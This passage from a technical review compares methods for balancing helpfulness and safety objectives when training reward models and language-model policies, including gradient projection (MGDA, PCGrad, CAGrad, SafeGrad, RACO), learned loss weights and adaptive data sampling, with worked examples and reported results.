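The oldest alternative is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun brought to multi-task deep learning in 2018. It considers every weighted average of the two gradients and picks the shortest:

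$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\|\alpha g_H+(1-\alpha)g_S\|^2, \qquad \alpha=\frac{g_S\cdot(g_S-g_H)}{\|g_H-g_S\|^2},$$

with α cut off at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. Here α is 3/13 and the direction is (2/13, 10/13), which lowers both losses by 0.62η. The two falls are equal because the shortest vector is perpendicular to the line joining the two gradients. If the shortest vector is zero, no small step improves both objectives and MGDA stops.

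Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad in 2020. It leaves the gradients alone unless their inner product is negative. If it is, PCGrad subtracts from each gradient the component that opposes the other, and then adds the results:

$$\tilde g_H=g_H-\frac{g_H\cdot g_S}{\|g_S\|^2}g_S, \qquad \tilde g_S=g_S-\frac{g_H\cdot g_S}{\|g_H\|^2}g_H.$$

The inner product is −4, so the projected gradients are (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2) and (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), which lowers helpfulness loss by 8η and safety loss by η.

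A developer who cares more about safety can project only the helpfulness gradient. The step is then (2, 2) + (−1, 1) = (1, 3), which lowers helpfulness loss by 4η and safety loss by 2η. The safety gradient alone would lower safety loss by the same amount, because the projected helpfulness gradient no longer affects safety loss to first order. Projecting only the safety gradient instead gives (4, 1), which raises safety loss by 3η, more than the plain sum does.

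Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), published by Liu and colleagues in 2021, starts from the average gradient g₀ and searches nearby for the direction that does most for the objective that gains least:

$$\max_{d}\ \min(g_H\cdot d,\ g_S\cdot d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The constant c, between 0 and 1, limits how far the step can depart from the average. In the example, CAGrad lowers safety loss only if c is above about 0.45.

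| Rule | Step | Equivalent safety weight | Helpfulness loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 1 | −12η | +2η |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (1.05, 0.95) | 1.9 | −4.2η | +0.1η |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 2.4 | −8η | −1η |
| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | (0.61, 1.39) | 2.8 | −2.4η | −0.8η |
| One-sided, protecting safety | (1, 3) | 3 | −4η | −2η |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 3.3 | −0.62η | −0.62η |

Each step in the table is a weighted sum of the two original gradients, so with two objectives, every rule in effect sets a safety weight w and a step length at each training step. In this example, one-sided projection gives the same step as a fixed weight of 3. A projection method can therefore beat a well-chosen fixed weight only if the best weight changes during training and the method follows the change.

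### What a projected step guarantees

The guarantees hold for small steps of plain gradient descent on the batch that supplied the gradients. On the first step of training, Adam's rescaling would turn every row of the table into a step along (1, 1), as it did earlier with the plain sum, so all six rules would have the same effect. Later steps use running averages and preserve more of the differences between the rules, but the rescaling can still turn a projected direction into one that harms safety.

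Contradictory labels are a harder limit because gradient projection cannot resolve them. If the helpfulness and safety labels on the robbery pair disagree, their gradients in a one-head reward model are exactly opposed. PCGrad then cancels both gradients and leaves the score gap unchanged, while one-sided projection discards the helpfulness label and keeps raising the refusal's score. The choice of algorithm therefore determines whether the safety label overrides the helpfulness label.

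### Policies trained on helpfulness and safety rewards

*ORPG* contains the cleanest comparison because several versions of its training differ only in how they combine the two gradients. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy by reinforcement learning, with two separate, fixed models scoring helpfulness and harmlessness. Higher scores are better, and each is an average over three training runs.

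| Update rule | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| Rebalanced, conflicts left in | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Rebalanced, conflicts projected | 5.589 | 6.904 |

PCGrad matched the plain sum because the two gradients never conflicted in either set of runs, so PCGrad had nothing to remove and the two algorithms were identical. The small differences between the first two rows are noise. The training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and a set with more dangerous requests might well have produced conflicts.

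The large gain came from a rule for gradients that *agree*. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, it dominates their sum even when both point roughly the same way. The rule turns the step partway towards the direction the sum would have if the ratio were only three, the square root of nine, and keeps the original sum's length. Gradients did conflict late in training in the two rebalanced versions, perhaps because those policies had already made the easy improvements to both objectives. Projecting the conflicting gradients added 0.026 to helpfulness and 0.045 to harmlessness, about a tenth and a quarter, respectively, of what rebalancing had added.

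Gradient length also mattered in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, again with separate, fixed reward models. Li and colleagues point out that the shorter gradient dominates MGDA's result. In the example above, MGDA gave ten-thirteenths of the weight to the short safety gradient. A short gradient often belongs to an objective the model has nearly finished learning, so MGDA may favor the objective that least needs improvement. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to the power p before applying MGDA.

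With p = 1 and two objectives, GAPO follows the average of the two unit-length gradients. With p = 2, it points in the same direction as PCGrad whenever the gradients conflict. In the example, it gives (1/13, 1.5/13), a shorter version of (2, 3). The results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for the two objectives, were as follows.

| Policy training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
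|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Adaptively weighted rewards | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Plain MGDA did about as well as adaptively weighted rewards on this dataset, but worse on both objectives on prompts from HH-RLHF. Dividing each gradient by its length, as GAPO does with p = 1, raised the share of harmless answers by about four points over MGDA without reducing helpfulness. Li and colleagues scored the policies with the same two reward models used to train them, so part of any gain could come from exploiting those models' errors. To check this, they also used GPT-4o as a judge on 129 helpfulness prompts and 83 red-teaming prompts. GAPO with p = 1 still did well, but p = 2 did clearly worse than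 p = 1.

The table doesn't include a fixed weighted sum, the first comparison a sceptic would want. Li and colleagues test one in a separate experiment, with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They compare it with a method that scales both gradients to unit length and adds them with the chosen weights, without projection or MGDA. This method usually did better at 0.4 and 0.6, while the ordinary weighted sum of rewards did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

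### Protecting safety from harmful training data

One-sided projection had its most impressive result in a different setting, where a company lets customers fine-tune its policy on their own data, which may include harmful answers. At each step, *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from 100 trusted safety examples. If the two conflict, it projects the customer's gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged.

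The main experiments fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma policy with a low-rank adapter on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification mixed with harmful requests and answers. When 5% of the data were harmful, a policy trained by simply mixing in the safety examples gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of harmful test prompts. When 25% were harmful, the rate was 37.5%. With SafeGrad, the rate rose only from 3.3% to 4.2%, and classification accuracy stayed near 94%.

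It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from projection, because SafeGrad also changes the safety loss. The usual loss trains the policy on fixed refusals, while SafeGrad's keeps the policy's whole output distribution close to the original model's. With 20% harmful data, the unsafe share was 32.7% for simple mixing, 11.7% for SafeGrad with the usual loss and 4.4% for the full method. So the new loss accounts for about seven points of the drop, and the other 21 seem to come from projection.

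But the two methods also weight safety differently. Pooling 100 safety examples with 1,000 others gives safety a weight of about 0.1, whereas SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives it a weight of 1. Yi and colleagues report no run that keeps the separate batches but adds the two gradients without projection. That run would have taken little compute, and it might have closed much of the gap.

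Their measurements of conflict make this more plausible. The cosine between the safety gradient and the customer's gradient was 0.02 with clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. At a cosine of −0.05, a plain sum with equal weights raises safety loss only if the customer's gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. That can happen with the distribution-matching loss, which has no gradient until the policy starts to drift, but it seems less likely with the usual loss. With clean data, learning a harmless task produced no measurable conflict with safety. The conflict came from harmful answers in the data, which directly contradict the safety examples.

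### Losses built from preference pairs

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the policy experiments closest to reward-model training. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model. DPO scores each answer by the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the two answers' scores. Each objective has its own labels and therefore its own gradient.

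Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad could correct too far towards the objective that the developer had weighted less. Their modified version, RACO, caps each objective's share of the correction at the developer's weight for it. Suppose helpfulness has weight 0.8 and safety 0.2, and CAGrad builds its correction from 30% helpfulness gradient and 70% safety gradient. RACO leaves helpfulness at 0.3 but cuts safety to 0.2, so helpfulness now makes up most of the correction. This follows the developer's stated preference, but it also reduces the protection for safety when safety already has little weight.

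On BeaverTails, a safety dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues trained four policies with 4 billion parameters each and compared RACO with two baselines, one of them a fixed weighted sum of the DPO losses. RACO did better in plots of the two scores across five weight settings. They also had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, telling it to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons in each of the eight pairings of policy and baseline. At equal weights it won between 47% and 71%, and fell below half in three of the eight. The percentages are all consistent with multiples of 1/166, which suggests a test of 83 or 166 prompts, so results within a few points of 50% are weak evidence of a difference.

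Chen and colleagues set c separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, while a plain weighted sum has no such setting. They also prove that wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, so training on a fixed weighted sum could have stopped at the same point. Any advantage of RACO must therefore come from reaching a better one of these points or reaching it sooner.

The same paper also tested RACO on summarising Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the two objectives. In 60% of the pairs the better summary was the longer one, so the labels conflicted. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each objective by applying a sigmoid to the difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the two summaries. On pairs with conflicting labels, the two measures always add up to 1, so one can rise only as the other falls, whatever the gradient method. RACO improved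 both averages, and the combined gain must have come entirely from the 40% of pairs whose labels agreed.

### An ablation outside safety

*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a relevant ablation, though its subject is online shopping. The researchers used a method called MMPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy to pick out and explain technical terms in product descriptions. MMPO ranks the objectives and makes each objective's gradient perpendicular to the gradients of those ranked above it. It then limits how far the update can go in each resulting direction, with limits taken from the gradients of prompts that spell out what a good answer needs.

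| Method | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.6% | 62.5% |
| With projection | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| With limits | 90.2% | 72.8% |
| With both | 93.4% | 74.6% |

Projection alone raised completeness by four points and lowered accuracy by one, although accuracy was among the objectives it was meant to protect. Nearly all of the improvement came from the limits. Even the four-point gain is hard to explain. If the columns of U are the perpendicular directions, the formula for the projected update is UUᵀg, where g is the summed gradient. Because g already lies in the space those directions span, UUᵀg = g and projection changes nothing. Either the code does something that the formula leaves out, or the difference comes from variation between training runs, which Mao and colleagues don't report.

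### A test on reward models

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, appear to be the only researchers to have applied one of these algorithms to a reward model's loss with safety among the objectives. They trained reward models on five sets of preference pairs: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and three covering summaries, answers based on web searches, and general assistance. Their method, MORE, uses MGDA to weight each dataset in every batch. The table gives accuracy on harmlessness pairs.

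| Backbone | Harmlessness data only | All five, mixed | All five, with MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | 69.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 74.8% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 74.8% | 73.9% | 73.2% |

The first two columns are themselves useful evidence of negative transfer. Both kinds of model trained for one epoch on roughly 40,000 harmlessness pairs, so the comparison comes close to the definition of negative transfer, and it covers much larger backbones than the 54 models of Tanwar and Atanasova. Mixing lowered accuracy by 4.5 points in the smallest model and 0.9 in the largest. With 2,312 test pairs, the 0.9-point drop is within sampling error. Zeng and colleagues report the top accuracy for the single-dataset models, which may slightly inflate the first column. The mixture also contains four other datasets, so the drop may not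 come from the helpfulness pairs.

MORE recovered none of the loss. Harmlessness accuracy stayed the same or fell on all four backbones, and helpfulness accuracy fell slightly on each. On the smallest backbone, average accuracy over the five datasets still rose by a point because accuracy on summaries rose by almost five points, so the average again hid the lack of a safety gain.

The benefit was in calibration. When a well-calibrated reward model gives the preferred answer a 70% chance, it is right about 70% of the time. MORE lowered the average calibration error on every backbone, for example from 0.057 to 0.046 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Zeng and colleagues then used the reward models to select the best of four sampled answers and trained policies on the selected answers. GPT-4 preferred the policies based on MORE in 44 or 45% of comparisons and the others in 32 to 34%. However,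 the safety results were less good. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's perplexity, where lower is better, improved from 16.9 to 12.0 on helpfulness data but worsened from 8.7 to 10.0 on harmlessness data. Perplexity on harmlessness data also worsened with the other two backbones.

This is weak evidence against projection in general. To save computation, MORE calculates its loss weights from the gradients of the reward head alone, a single layer with a few thousand parameters. MGDA's guarantee of joint improvement therefore covers only that layer. The objectives could conflict sharply throughout the backbone, which holds nearly all the parameters, without affecting the loss weights. Nobody seems to have published a test of PCGrad, CAGrad or one-sided projection on the helpfulness and safety losses of a reward model.

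### The cost of separate gradients

A plain weighted sum needs one backward pass, which calculates how each parameter affects the loss. Projection needs a separate backward pass for each objective and must store at least one gradient while it computes the next. For a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, each stored gradient takes 14 gigabytes. Combining the gradients takes little computation because, as *ORPG* explains, two squared lengths and one inner product are enough to determine the coefficients.

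In tests by Yi and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning used 7.3 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory. SafeGrad used 14.4 with the usual safety loss and 27.7 with the distribution-matching loss, which also requires running the original model. Adapters keep the stored gradients small because only the adapter's parameters need gradients.

Li and colleagues take a shortcut like the one in MORE and use only the gradients of the policy's last layer. The measurements on attention heads showed that gradient cosines can differ considerably across a network, so last-layer gradients may not represent those of other layers well. No study here compares the shortcut with full gradients on the same task.

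### Whether a tuned weight does as well

Two papers from 2022 cast doubt on this whole family of methods. Kurin and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, argued that adding up the losses often works as well as the specialised algorithms. Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about tuned weighted sums in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* This view had gained support by 2025, when *AutoScale* cited several large experiments in which weighted sums did as well as the specialised methods or better.

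Defenders of specialised methods have two main replies. The first is that a weighted sum can't reach every compromise between tasks, which Hu and colleagues proved for some linear networks with three or more tasks. The second is that good weights take a lot of compute to find. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that equal weights can leave some tasks performing badly, and *AutoScale* points out that searching for better weights takes several training runs, while a specialised method takes one.

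The second reply is weaker for a reward model with two objectives, because there is only one ratio to choose. Five runs would cover a sensible range and take perhaps two and a half times the compute of a single run with projection. Training a reward model also usually takes little compute compared with the reinforcement learning that follows. But a developer who split safety into nine categories would have nine ratios to choose, and trying every combination of five values for each would take almost two million runs.

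The sceptics' case remains fairly strong after the newer results on language models. PCGrad did no better than a plain sum in *ORPG*, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues the scaled gradients did better than weighted rewards at some weights and worse at others. RACO's results are the best evidence against the sceptics, because Chen and colleagues compared it with a weighted sum at several weights, though only RACO had an extra setting to tune. The debate has also spread beyond multi-task learning. In *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) treat each class in a single classification task as its own objective, with up to 100 classes, and compare fixed weights with MGDA and several newer methods.

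A fairly simple experiment would help show whether the benefit of one-sided projection in reward models comes from giving safety more weight. A researcher would train a mixed model with one-sided projection and record the safety weight implied by each step, which is 3 in the example above. They would then train a second model on the same data with the safety weight fixed at the average of the recorded values. If the two models ranked safety pairs equally well, the benefit would have come from the added weight, and a developer could get it without computing a second gradient.

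## Tests of loss weighting and data sampling

With two objectives, gradient projection amounts to choosing a new safety weight at every training step. Developers can also set that weight themselves or change how often training samples safety pairs. One sampling rule has helped neglected objectives in reward models, but safety was not one of them. The larger studies of weighting and sampling trained policies rather than reward models.

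### Weights and sampling shares

The simplest method minimises L_H + wL_S with a fixed w. Sampling has the same effect on average. If safety pairs make up a share q of the training draws, the expected gradient is (1 − q)g_H + qg_S, which points in the same direction as g_H + wg_S when

$$w=\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A safety weight of 3 therefore corresponds to drawing 75% of the pairs from the safety data.

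The two methods differ more when safety data are scarce, though neither adds information about safety. Anthropic's second batch had 52,000 helpfulness pairs and 2,000 safety pairs. Sampling the two sets equally over 54,000 draws would use each safety pair 13.5 times on average, so the model might memorise these pairs. Weighting the loss equally would instead use every pair once and multiply each safety pair's loss by 26. A batch of 128 pairs would then contain about five safety pairs, which would supply about half the weight in the update and make it noisy.

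*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that a single reward model trained on pooled data can rank outcomes exactly as one group of users does if that group supplies a large enough share of the preferences. The paper tests this on a crowd in which the majority favours one target and contributes ten times as much data as the others.

Sampling can also balance how often different scores appear. For their two-headed reward model, Wen and colleagues sorted rated answers into bins by score and drew a fixed number from each, so that common scores wouldn't dominate the sample.

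### Projection as a changing weight

When the two gradients conflict, one-sided projection takes the step g_H + wg_S with

$$w = 1-\frac{g_H\cdot g_S}{\|g_S\|^2}.$$

In the running example, where g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (−1, 1), this gives w = 1 + 4/2 = 3 and the step (1, 3). PCGrad's step is 1.25g_H + 3g_S, so it also enlarges the helpfulness gradient.

When the two gradients don't conflict, one-sided projection gives the safety gradient a weight of 1. If the safety gradient shrinks to (−0.1, 0.1) while the helpfulness gradient stays the same, the weight rises to 21. With these gradients, a fixed weight of 3 would raise the safety loss by 0.34η. The safety gradient is small when the reward model already ranks its safety pairs correctly and confidently, so projection gives safety the most weight when extra weight is least needed.

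Tuned fixed weights matched the specialised methods in the 2022 comparisons, so changing the weights during training seems to have added little there. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* also found that final performance depends heavily on training settings, so a poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look good. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many specialised methods work partly as regularisation, which would explain why a plain sum of losses with ordinary regularisation performed as well.

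### Learning the weights during training

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, proposed learning the weights along with the network. Their method gives each objective a noise level σ. For two classification losses, a category that includes the Bradley-Terry loss, training approximately minimises

$$\frac{L_H}{\sigma_H^2}+\frac{L_S}{\sigma_S^2}+\log\sigma_H+\log\sigma_S.$$

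A large σ reduces an objective's weight, and the log terms stop σ from growing without limit. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ² = 2L, so each weight settles at 1/(2L) and the objective with the lower loss gets more weight.

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, adjust the lengths of the gradients instead. At each step, GradNorm measures the length G_i of each objective's weighted gradient, usually in the last shared layer, and moves the weights towards the target

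$$G_i = \bar G \, r_i^{\alpha}, \qquad r_i=\frac{L_i(t)/L_i(0)}{\text{average of } L_j(t)/L_j(0)}.$$

Here Ḡ is the average gradient length, and r_i is above 1 for an objective whose loss has fallen less than average. GradNorm updates the weights by gradient descent on the total distance between the gradient lengths and these targets, then rescales the weights to sum to the number of objectives. The developer chooses α. At α = 0 the targets are equal for all objectives, and larger values raise the targets for objectives that are learning slowly.

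The two methods can pull in opposite directions. Suppose both losses started at 0.69 and helpfulness has fallen to 0.62 but safety to 0.21, perhaps because refusals are easy to learn. With the gradients from the running example and the helpfulness weight set to 1, the methods aim for these weights:

| Rule | Safety weight | Helpfulness loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty weighting | 3.0 | −4.0η | −2.0η |
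| GradNorm, α = 0 | 2.8 | −4.7η | −1.7η |
| GradNorm, α = 1 | 0.9 | −12.2η | +2.1η |

GradNorm at α = 0 lowers both losses here without considering the angle between the gradients. More generally, a small descent step along the sum of two equally long gradients can't raise either loss. At α = 1, GradNorm gives safety less weight because its loss has fallen by a larger fraction, and the safety loss then rises. Uncertainty weighting favors safety in this case, but it would favor helpfulness if noisy labels kept the safety loss high.

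Both methods did well on images. Kendall and colleagues trained networks to label objects and estimate depth. The depth error was 0.640 pixels for a network trained on depth alone, 0.573 with the best fixed weight and 0.533 with learned weights. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues found uncertainty weighting less stable in a simulation, because its weights grew too fast as the losses fell.

In another experiment, they trained networks to estimate depth, object labels and surface orientation. Equal weights caused clear negative transfer, raising the orientation error to 0.192 from 0.169 when training on orientation alone. GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training, reduced the error to 0.174, and fixed weights derived from GradNorm reduced it to 0.171. Most of the harm was therefore what Jiang and colleagues call weak negative transfer, and fixed weights were enough to remove it.

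### Drawing more data for weak dimensions

The *Hummer* study contains the most relevant test on reward models. Wu, Jiang and colleagues start by drawing equally from all n dimensions of a dataset. Every 128 steps they measure the accuracy u_i on each dimension and update its share λ_i of the batch:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \eta\,(\bar u-u_i),$$

where ū is the average accuracy and η here sets how fast the shares change. They then rescale the shares to add up to 1.

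Suppose a reward model has 75% accuracy on helpfulness and 65% on safety, each with half the batch, and η = 1. The average is 70%, so the helpfulness share falls to 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and the safety share rises to 0.55. In a batch of 128, after rounding down, safety gets 70 pairs and helpfulness gets 57. This split corresponds to a safety weight of about 1.2. If the accuracies stay the same, the next update moves the shares to 0.40 and 0.60, and the shares keep moving as long as the gap in accuracy remains.

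Wu, Jiang and colleagues trained reward models with and without this rule on Hummer and on a filtered version that leaves out pairs with small differences in quality. A lower conflict score means later training on one dimension does less damage to the others.

| Dataset | Sampling rule | Conflict score | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummer | No | 14.35 | 68.55 |
| Hummer | Yes | 11.04 | 71.52 |
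| Hummer, filtered | No | 12.92 | 70.39 |
| Hummer, filtered | Yes | 9.62 | 72.13 |

The sampling rule improved the conflict score by about three points and the RewardBench score by two or three points on both datasets. But it barely reduced the share of jailbreak pairs in which the reward model preferred the harmful answer, which went from 46.6% to 46.4% on Hummer and from 46.4% to 46.3% on the filtered version. Hummer has no safety dimension, so there was no safety data to sample more often.

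In a further experiment, closer to the usual shortage of safety data, Wu, Jiang and colleagues gave four of the six dimensions ten times as many pairs as the other two, tone and specificity. Pooling all the pairs worked well for the best-represented dimensions but failed on the two small ones. Drawing equally from all six achieved only 70% to 95% of the adaptive rule's performance. Pooling might likewise fail on a small safety dataset, though tone and specificity conflict less with the other dimensions than safety does with helpfulness.

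The rule pushes all accuracies towards the same level, even when some objectives are easier than others, and this weakness matters for safety. If a reward model could reach 95% accuracy on safety but only 75% on helpfulness, the rule would keep moving data from safety to helpfulness while safety accuracy was still far below 95%.

### Matching the single-objective models

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, avoid this problem by comparing each objective with its own specialist. They first train one model per dataset and record its loss on every preference pair. They then train a joint model to minimise the largest average shortfall:

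$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z),\,0\},$$

where θ is the joint model, θ_i the specialist for dataset D_i and z a preference pair. If the joint model has an average loss of 0.60 on helpfulness against the specialist's 0.58, and 0.35 on safety against 0.20, safety is further behind despite its lower loss. AutoMixAlign shifts the emphasis towards safety by either reweighting the losses or drawing more safety pairs. Pairs on which the joint model already matches the specialist no longer affect training.

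Corrado and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter policies trained with DPO. One experiment combined UltraFeedback, for helpfulness, with the harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. IFEval measures how well a policy follows precise instructions, AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness, and ToxiGen measures how well it avoids toxic language. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

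| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 35.3 | 8.6 | 51.6 |
| Helpfulness only | 42.5 | 17.6 | 36.1 |
| Harmlessness only | 29.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 |
| Both, pooled | 41.2 | 6.9 | 99.99 |
| Both, drawn equally | 44.2 | 15.5 | 99.9 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 44.6 | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 44.6 | 16.9 | 99.99 |

Joint training hardly affected harmlessness under any of these methods, although ToxiGen is a narrow test of safety because a policy can avoid toxic language and still explain how to rob a bank. The larger effect was on helpfulness, where pooling lowered the AlpacaEval score by almost 11 points compared with helpfulness training alone. Drawing equally from both datasets recovered 8.6 of those points, and the adaptive version with resampling added another 1.4.

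A second experiment added a coding dataset and used different helpfulness data. Reweighting had the best average over five benchmarks, 54.4% against 51.0% for pooling. But it had the lowest ToxiGen score of the four jointly trained policies, 95.9% against 99.9% for pooling, which means that about 4% of its answers were toxic, compared with 0.1% for pooling. Resampling had a slightly lower average than reweighting, 53.2%, but kept ToxiGen at 99.8%. Drawing equally, which had worked well in the first experiment, had the lowest average, 45.0%.

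Corrado and colleagues show why resampling can make better use of a large safety dataset than reweighting. They combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a small coding dataset, and treated each copy as a separate task. Reweighting draws equally from all 11 tasks, so it uses only about 1,136 safety pairs in an epoch, and the share of non-toxic answers never rose above 90%. Resampling quickly shifted towards the safety data, and the share reached almost 100%.

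AutoMixAlign requires only a loss for each preference pair, so a developer could apply it to a reward model by replacing the DPO loss with the Bradley-Terry loss. Training the specialists roughly doubles the number of training steps, but one of them, the safety-only reward model, is needed anyway as a baseline for measuring negative transfer. AutoMixAlign would be a sensible method to test next, provided the safety specialist doesn't simply prefer refusals.

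### Nine algorithms tested on policies

The 2022 comparison of fixed weights and specialised methods left open whether its result holds in reinforcement learning. Lu and Jiang tested nine algorithms on policies in that setting. Five combine the rewards into one score: a fixed weighted sum, a Lagrangian method that enforces minimum levels, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, PAMA and dynamic reward weighting. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, work with the gradients.

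The main experiments trained policies with about 1.5 billion parameters to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. Fixed rules scored all three objectives. For example, an answer was clear if it marked its final result and showed its steps. Lu and Jiang define interference as a fall in one objective from its peak, by more than 15% of its range and more than a noise threshold, while another objective improves. They ran ten methods, including their own, COVER, on each of three policies. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell.

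Interference depended more on the policy than on the algorithm. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two Qwen2.5 policies, and on Qwen3-1.7B, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy again fell on every policy tested except Qwen3-8B.

A control run shows that most of the decline came from training on several objectives. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone, it finished at 53.5%, against 35.9% with all three objectives. Despite this large negative transfer, the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative on all three policies and approached zero as training went on.

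### How a combined score can lower one reward

To explain the interference, Lu and Jiang look at the answers a policy currently produces. Let s be the combined score and r_m the reward for objective m. A small training step that increases s, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy, changes the average reward by

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y(r_m,s)\big].$$

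The covariance is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to score well on objective m. If the covariance is negative on average, the step lowers that objective.

Their simplest example has two possible answers, one good and one bad by the standard of objective m. If p is the probability of the bad answer, the covariance is

$$p(1-p)(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})(s_{\text{good}}-s_{\text{bad}}),$$

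which is negative whenever the combined score favours the bad answer. Take the robbery request and suppose the policy gives the plan 20% of the time and refuses otherwise. The refusal has a safety reward of 1 and the plan 0, but the combined score is 0.4 for the refusal and 0.6 for the plan. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.032. With η = 1, one step raises the probability of the plan to 23%, and ten steps raise it to 65%. The average combined score improves throughout.

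This law covers only small steps, and it doesn't explain all the results. On instruction following, the helpfulness reward, which was just a word count capped at 150, had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and declined, as expected. On the maths problems, however, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang suggest that optimisation can also stall at poor solutions that favour the easy objectives, and that this is more likely when the policy gives the best answer little probability. Their theory depends on quantities that take too much computation to calculate for a modern language model.

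### Raising the weight of a lagging reward

COVER applies the covariance law during training. It keeps a moving average c̄_m of the covariance between each reward and the weight that the training algorithm gives each answer. When the average is below a target c*_m, COVER raises that objective's weight λ_m:

$$\log\lambda_m \leftarrow \log\lambda_m + \eta_\lambda\max(c_m^*-\bar c_m,\,0).$$

COVER never lowers a weight directly, although an objective's share falls when another weight rises. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems depend on the target for accuracy, given here in the units Lu and Jiang use:

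| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Conciseness | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

At the highest target, accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435 and conciseness fell by a tenth. Training on accuracy alone raised accuracy to 0.535. With targets of 0.20 or higher, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. A fixed schedule that also raised the weight at every step might have worked just as well.

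Lu and Jiang compared COVER on instruction following with weights fixed at COVER's own averages. COVER scored 0.714 for following constraints and the fixed weights scored 0.676, which Lu and Jiang take as a sign that timing matters. But the fixed weights did better on helpfulness, 0.764 against 0.729, so the two runs may just be different compromises. COVER also failed to stop a collapse in the quality of summaries, and with a 7-billion-parameter policy only one of its four targets reliably helped.

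We can learn little about safety from the paper's one safety experiment, because it used a classifier for toxic language and the policy already scored 0.999 on harmlessness before training. Almost every answer had the same harmlessness reward, so the covariance was close to zero. COVER therefore kept raising the weight on harmlessness until it reached about 70% of the total weight, but the harmlessness score didn't change. Low covariance can mean that an objective is at risk of getting worse, but it can also mean that the objective has no room left to improve.

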